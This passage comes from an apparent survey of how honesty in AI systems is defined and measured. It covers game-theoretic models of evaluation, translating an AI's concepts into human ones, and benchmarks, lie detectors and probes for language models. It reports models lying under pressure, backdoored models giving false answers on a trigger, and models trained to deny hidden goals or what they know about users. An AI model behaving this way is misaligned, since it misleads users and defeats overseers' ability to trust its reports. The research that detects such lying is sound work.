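Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games have Nash equilibria under fairly mild conditions, but they argue that these equilibria allow behaviour that makes no sense. The human's policy must cover both tests, including the capability test that the human knows is not happening. The human's choice in that test doesn't affect their expected payoff, so a best response can include deciding at random there. In one equilibrium, the AI always reports "low", while the human deploys after true reports in the honesty test and would decide at random in the capability test.

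The AI, however, thinks that the human believes in the capability test. A human who believed in it, and knew that the AI always reports "low", would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 by always deploying, more than by deciding at random. The AI therefore has no reason to expect the human to decide at random.

This objection gets stronger if the human would decide at random in the capability test. The AI then expects to earn 0 whatever it reports, so every policy is a best response. In the honesty test, deploying only after true reports is best for the human whatever the AI does. Every AI policy, from complete truthfulness to constant lying, is therefore part of some Nash equilibrium, so we cannot use the concept to predict whether this AI will tell the truth.

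#### Repeated best responses

Their alternative gives each agent a limited number of levels of belief. It starts at the deepest level, works out the best policy for an agent with those beliefs, and uses that policy to solve the level above. In the evaluation game, it goes as follows:

1. Assume the AI thinks that the human expects truthful reports.
2. In the capability test, a human who expected this would deploy after "low" and not after "high".
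3. The AI's best response to such a human is always to report "low".
4. The real human predicts this, sees the AI's capability, and deploys only if the report is true.

On average, the AI earns 0.8 and the human 0.9. In this solution, unlike in the Nash equilibrium, every agent expects the others to respond sensibly to their own beliefs.

The result depends on the first step, which is an assumption, not a best response. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that people may expect truthfulness by default. Suppose instead that the AI thinks the human expects it always to say "low", and that 30% of AIs are highly capable. Deploying after "low" would then give the human an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the human would not deploy, and the AI would gain nothing by saying "low". To predict whether an agent will lie, we may need to know what it thinks people expect of it as well as what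 it thinks they want.

### When the agent has no variable for the question

The human and the AI disagree about an arrow and a payoff, but both of their models include a variable for the AI's capability. If a questioner asks about a variable Y that is missing from the agent's model, P^A(Y = y | o) is undefined, so the agent has no best guess about Y. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be in that case. An incomplete-information diagram can contain models with different variables, which is why Foxabbott and colleagues hope it will help with eliciting latent knowledge. However, it does not translate between the models.

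Christiano and colleagues expect each of the human's variables to be a function of the system's variables. If the vault's system has variables only for points in space, it finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

We can extend the best-guess criterion in the same way. If Z stands for the system's variables and g for the translation, the probability of an answer y is

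the sum of P^A(Z = z | o) over all values z for which g(z) = y

and the honest answer is the one with the largest sum. Suppose the system gives probability 0.30 to one position in the robber's bag and 0.07 to each of ten positions in the vault. The most probable position is in the bag, but the honest answer is "in the vault", with probability 0.70. The system has to translate its probabilities before choosing a best guess, not afterwards.

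Whether an answer is honest in this sense depends on g. If g translated "the diamond is in the vault" as "the camera shows a diamond", a system that had registered the theft could still say "the diamond is in the vault" and count as honest.

#### Finding the translation

Some mismatches between people's concepts and an AI's are fairly easy to picture. People might think in terms of solid objects and an AI in terms of atoms, or an AI might predict social trends without referring to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people would not recognise the AI's variables as concepts at all.

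A human simulator does as well as a direct translator on questions that people can answer, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalising the simulator for how it computes its answers. They found a possible way around each penalty.

| Penalty for | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| complexity | the simulator has to contain the human's whole model | translating from a very large model may be more complex still |
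| computation time | the translator can reuse what the system has already worked out | human reasoning may be quick to imitate on the training questions |
| relying on variables the system computes late | the simulator needs the final footage, but the translator does not | the system may know early on that nobody will notice a theft, before it knows whether there will be one |
| working with many different systems | the translator fits only one system's variables | the simulator can check which system it is attached to and talk nonsense for all others |
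| inconsistency between cases | the simulator treats each case separately | a dishonest reporter can make its stories consistent |

They considered the time penalty more promising than the complexity penalty, because developers might find training questions hard enough to make simulation slow.

An older proposal uses the structure of the two models instead of labelled answers. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that adopts a new model of the world and must carry over goals defined in the old one. The paper proposes finding a function from the new model's states to the old model's states under which both make similar predictions about sensory data, regardless of what the states are called. The same kind of function could translate answers. But a perfect fake looks just like the diamond, so predictions about the footage would not show which state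 to translate as "the diamond is in the vault". The translation would have to rely on other differences, such as thieves replacing diamonds with fakes but not fakes with diamonds.

#### Concepts that are sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be certain that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of either agent's latent variable. Alice's variable is "natural" if, in addition, X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine it.

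The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. We can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us almost no information about those of another some distance away.

If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable always determines it. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. Alice's variable is a function of X₁, and also a function of X₂.
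2. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so these two functions are independent too.
3. The two functions are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary.
4. Once we know Bob's variable, Alice's can therefore have only one value.

No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each.

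Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that same result.

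If Alice is the questioner and Bob is the AI, a translation of her question exists whenever her concept is natural. But she could then answer it herself by observing either X₁ or X₂. If a thief leaves no trace in the footage, she can't tell from it whether the diamond is in the vault, so the guarantee does not cover the case that Christiano and colleagues care about most. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, which is less likely if the AI knows much more than she does. It establishes only that a translation exists, so someone would still have to find it.

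#### Questions with no translation

Some concepts may have no counterpart in a better model. Early chemists believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. If one of them asked a modern chemist how much phlogiston a log contained, the answer "none" would mislead them into thinking the log could not burn. The modern chemist would do better to reject the question and explain combustion. The best-guess criterion would count that reply as honest only if the modeller included it as a possible answer and specified when it is the right one.

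## Language models: testing honesty when beliefs cannot be read directly

We could apply the best-guess criterion to a referee or a signaller by writing down the subjective model and calculating the best guess. A language model observes its prompt and the text it has written so far, but nobody can read its best guess directly, so researchers compare its answers with a substitute for that guess.

| Substitute | What researchers treat as the model's best guess |
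|---|---|
| neutral questions | the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie |
| consistency | the value that best explains its answers to many prompts |
| stated confidence | the probability it reports when asked |
| context | whatever the prompt clearly establishes |
| training | whatever it had to learn to do well in training |
| probes | what a classifier detects in its internal activity |

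### Asking with and without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about the same fact with and without an incentive to lie. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The researchers also ask about it directly three times with neutral prompts and, for yes-or-no facts, indirectly in two more questions. If all these answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. They count the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

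The table applies this rule to some possible answers about the poverty rate. The last column assumes that consistent neutral answers reveal the model's best guess.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | MASK | Best-guess criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | honest | honest |
| above 5% | below 5% | lie | dishonest |
| below 5% | below 5% | honest, but inaccurate | honest, but untruthful |
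| below 5% | above 5% | lie | dishonest, but truthful |
| above 5% | "estimates vary" | evasion | dishonest |
| inconsistent | either | no belief | unknown |

MASK can thus distinguish a lie from an answer that is wrong through ignorance, which a test of factual accuracy cannot do. The distinction matters because, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

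The lie rates of ten leading models from 2024 and early 2025 ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of these models had an honest policy, since an honest policy never departs from the best guess. But the prompts were designed to elicit lies, so the rates do not measure how often the models lie in ordinary use.

The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model could score 100% by never taking a position. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the items. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%, it must have evaded the question or had no consistent belief on at least 27%.

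#### When the pressure changes the belief

MASK compares a model's answer under pressure with its best guess without pressure, which works only if the pressure doesn't change the best guess. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the poverty rate being above 5%. The pressure prompt then mentions a new survey whose findings, by the model's estimate, are five times as likely if the rate is below 5%. The odds that the rate is above 5% fall from 4:1 to 4:5, and the probability falls to 0.44. "Below 5%" is now the honest answer, but MASK would classify it as a lie because it contradicts the best guess from the neutral prompts.

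Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim new evidence, along with obvious fiction and role-play. To check their labels, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but the check is another neutral question, and a model might lie in reply to neutral questions too.

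### Consistency across questions

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, object that nobody can assume a model answers neutral prompts honestly. They gave 16 models puzzles about invented people, with a list of who can contact whom and rules for passing messages. Each model had to say whether one person could reach another through a long chain of contacts, and also answer a shorter question that depended on the same fact. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief, and measure how often a model gets the long question wrong but the short one right.

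Ignorance can produce the same pattern. A model that gets 90% of the short questions right and guesses on the long ones would show this pattern 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second score, which compares accuracy on complete chains with accuracy on broken ones. Random guessing gives equal accuracy on both, but a preference for one kind of answer makes the accuracies differ. They take high values on both scores as evidence of deception, and for most models both scores rose as the puzzles got harder.

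However, a model might assume that a long chain is complete unless it notices a gap. It would do well on complete chains and short questions but badly on broken chains, so both scores would be high. Its wrong answers could still be its best guesses. A model can contradict itself without being dishonest, like the referee who gave incompatible answers about the number of offside players.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use consistency to estimate the belief itself. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might be the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, the model answered 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1,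 that would explain all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log( P(yes) / P(no) ) = α + β × log( z / (1 − z) )

where α and β describe how the model responds to that prompt. If β is large, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as z passes a certain point.

Some prompts present the same decision in different ways: as a rule to act if the probability is above one third, as a choice in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet at 2:1. If the probability is z, acting avoids an expected loss of 2z and risks an expected loss of 1 − z, so it is worthwhile if z is above 1/3. This resembles Richens and Everitt's method of inferring an agent's beliefs from the point at which its choice changes.

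Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Since z estimates the probability in the subjective model, we could use it to calculate a best guess. But a model that consistently acted on a false story would produce a z that fitted the story.

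### Asking how sure the model is

In Smolin and Wilder's data, the probabilities that models stated measured z fairly well, especially for capable models. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested whether such reports reveal deception. After each answer, the model reported how likely the answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly it could defend the answer ("commitment"). Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and the answer, but not these reports, and flagged attempts to mislead.

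Asking for a false answer lowered reported belief much more than commitment. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to give false answers to ethical dilemmas in an honest-sounding way, its deceptive answers averaged 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When they also demanded maximum certainty, belief was 0.05 and commitment rose to 0.85. Commitment matters because people respond to it. When readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

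The models also misled people without being told to. The table gives results for two sets of prompts that create pressure to deceive. The first two columns of figures show how often the monitor flagged an answer under a neutral system prompt. The last two show how well low reported belief identified flagged answers, measured by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC scores also include answers given under a system prompt that asked the models to be persuasive but correct.

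| Model | Flagged, DeceptionBench | Flagged, MASK | AUROC, DeceptionBench | AUROC, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 27% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 57% | 22% | 0.72 | 0.83 |

A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced only 11% and 8% flagged answers under the neutral system prompt, too few for a precise comparison.

A model's reported belief in a deceptive answer might be low only because of the prompt that led to that answer. To check, Asad and colleagues showed Qwen and GLM their answers again in a new conversation with only the original question and the answer. The models gave the flagged answers average probabilities between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

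#### Low confidence and hedged replies

Reported belief approximates P^A(Y = d | o), the probability that the agent gives to its own answer d, whereas honesty depends on whether the agent considers any other answer more probable. The referee who honestly said that no attackers were offside, while thinking this probably false, would report a low belief in his answer. The results of the two tests therefore diverge most easily when a question has many possible answers.

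We can assess a hedged reply if the model states its confidence. If a model gives a 60% chance that the poverty rate was above 5%, we can compare that figure with the probability it gives elsewhere. This fits the second way of reading a question listed by Friedl and colleagues, as a request for probabilities instead of a best guess. MASK counts a vague reply such as "some people say" as evasion, even if the model is uncertain and says so candidly.

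#### False answers that the model endorses

Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. With that trigger, versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 assigned their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen model, the confidence measures distinguished false answers from true ones no better than chance.

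If the trigger changes what the model believes, its answers are honest but false, like those of the weather reporter from the desert. If the trigger doesn't change its beliefs, the model is dishonest about both the fact and its confidence. Asad and colleagues say the models behave as though they believed the false answers, but the models' reports alone cannot rule out dishonesty.

### Taking beliefs from the context or from training

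A test can avoid relying on self-reports if something else establishes what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, study "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that a model believes to be false. They say that a model believes a statement in a given context if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a program the model has just run.
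2. Some pressure leads the model to deny the statement, but it very probably affirms it after a minimal change that removes the pressure.
3. The model did well in training on text that it could predict well only by learning that the statement is true.

The second condition resembles the MASK test. As with the best-guess criterion, a statement the speaker believes to be false can turn out to be true, as Ibbieta's answer that Gris was in the cemetery did.

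The first condition gives a different result from the best-guess criterion when a model overlooks or distrusts the evidence, as the suspicious referee did when he disbelieved the accurate flags in front of him. The conditions can also conflict. Suppose a web page in the prompt clearly states that a bridge opened in 1931, but the model learned in training that it opened in 1932. The first condition implies that the model believes 1931, and the third implies that it believes 1932. Either answer then counts as a knowing falsehood, although one of them may well be the model's best guess.

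#### Facts in the speaker's prompt

Abdulhai and colleagues also supply the facts in the context. For example, the seller's private instructions list the house's true features. Across four kinds of conversation and eight models, they found deception in about 26% of the speaker's turns when the instructions gave the speaker an ordinary goal, such as persuading a buyer to visit. Models trained with human feedback averaged 43%. Explicit instructions to deceive increased deception by up to 31% over the models' usual behaviour.

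Their main measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the facts and leaves out the speaker's beliefs, so it is closer to a test of truthfulness than of honesty. A seller that misread its instructions and sincerely called a small house spacious would get the same score as one that lied. The rate per turn is also not directly comparable with MASK's lie rate, because one conversation can contain several deceptive turns.

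#### Has training produced a belief or just a habit?

A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may have learned the words as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing. If a lie detector fails to flag such models as lying, the reason might be that they are not lying.

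Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model believed its user was a woman. When she asked for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to a bakery, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew she was female but should deny this, and told her it had no information about her gender. The translation is evidence of belief in the behavioural sense used for the war game, because the model acted as if the user were female.

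They then tested four lie detectors, scoring each by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. When prompts told ordinary versions of the models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82.

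The last result is partly circular, since Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They point out that the problem is general, because researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they can already detect the lie in some setting. This method therefore cannot measure how well a detector works on lies that leave no such evidence.

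### Probes and the problem of role-play

Two of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested were probes, which are classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe is useful for testing honesty only if it tracks what the model believes, and role-play makes those beliefs unclear. A model instructed to act as a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, but gives the correct answer without that instruction. We could assign one subjective model to the usual assistant and another to the character. The flat-earth answer would then be honest under the character's subjective model and dishonest under the assistant's.

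von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use what they call the default belief, which is the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They count any contradiction of it as a lie, even in character, because the falsehood can do users the same harm. The traditional definition of lying makes the opposite choice about an actor on a stage. Ren and colleagues avoid the question by leaving obvious role-play out of MASK.

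To test existing probes, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered each question once as the usual assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so ignorance does not explain the characters' wrong answers. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

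| What the probe learned from | Answers with their original prompts | All answers with the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| true and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

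In the first column of results, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. In the second column, the true and false answers both follow the character's prompt, which removes this clue, and two of the probes then do worse than chance.

The compliance test suggests why. The model is told to solve a sum and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. The first three probes usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. They had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, because following instructions and being truthful often go together in their training data, as they do in ordinary use.

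Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe, which is new, on cases where the instructions conflict with the truth, so its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence that it tracks the default belief. Other misleading clues probably remain, since a probe that passed their compliance test and two similar tests on Gemma 4 still did far worse than guessing when all the answers followed the character's prompt.

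Hollinsworth and colleagues used larger probes and trained them on 163,016 conversations, in most of which the context establishes which statements are false. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. On two sets of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997.

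Seven of those eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose detectors had performed poorly on them. The larger training set may explain some of the improvement. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the written reasoning, so their results do not show how well the probes would detect lies that the reasoning did not reveal.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

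All of these tests except Abdulhai and colleagues' measure work only if the model has beliefs that its answers can match or contradict. Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and as a by-product, people came to track the truth about many things. A language model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. This reply defeats the argument from word prediction but does not show that models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none.

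#### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dispositional theories define belief by how an agent tends to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which an agent believes something if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires in a world where that belief and its other beliefs were true. For example, if a travel program aims to get its user to the capital of France and books a ticket to Paris, it acts as though Paris is the capital. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that "language agents", which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires under almost all the theories it considers.

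Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is enough to identify a language model's beliefs. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not want them. They also noted in 2024 that language models did no long-term planning and acted only by producing text. That objection is weaker now that models work as agents with tools. Smolin and Wilder's results also weaken it, since capable models responded fairly consistently to bets and costs that existed only in the prompt.

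Those results bear most directly on interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, the results are evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least about the kinds of cases in the experiment. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful idea for predicting what these models do.

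#### Beliefs as internal representations

Representational theories of belief require internal representations, not just predictable behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these models process information using representations, as biological minds do, or rely entirely on memorisation and table lookup. A system that only did the latter, like the weather reporter that was just an enormous list, would have no internal belief for a probe to find.

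Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a pattern inside a model is like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the pattern usually matches the truth on questions the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and the rules of probability, and does not change when somebody rephrases a statement.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works for different subjects.
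- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to say.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, they had tested probes that identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added statements containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had met the accuracy standard on the original statements without finding anything coherent. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a coherent pattern could track "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth.

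To test whether a model uses the pattern, researchers can alter the pattern and see how the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If changing the pattern for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that pattern.

The formal definition of honesty needs coherence most of all, because the subjective model assigns probabilities to everything at once. It doesn't require accuracy, since honest agents can be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy on practical grounds, because an observer has little reason to think that a pattern represents belief unless it matches the truth on easy questions.

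#### Whose belief, and when?

Even if language models have beliefs, it is not obvious what has them. The candidates include the trained network, the character it is playing and the copy of it in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning about a case, then continued from the same point several times and measured its beliefs separately in each continuation. They found its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A neutral question in a new conversation may therefore reveal a different best guess from the one the model had when it gave its original answer. The formal criterion can account for this if the modeller includes the reasoning so far among the model's observations.

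Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model and try to avoid claims about minds or consciousness. Their definition of honesty can therefore be used with either a behavioural or a representational account of belief, but it needs one of them to supply the best guess. If a language model has nothing that counts as a belief, its answers are neither honest nor dishonest under the definition, though they can still be true or false and can mislead a listener.
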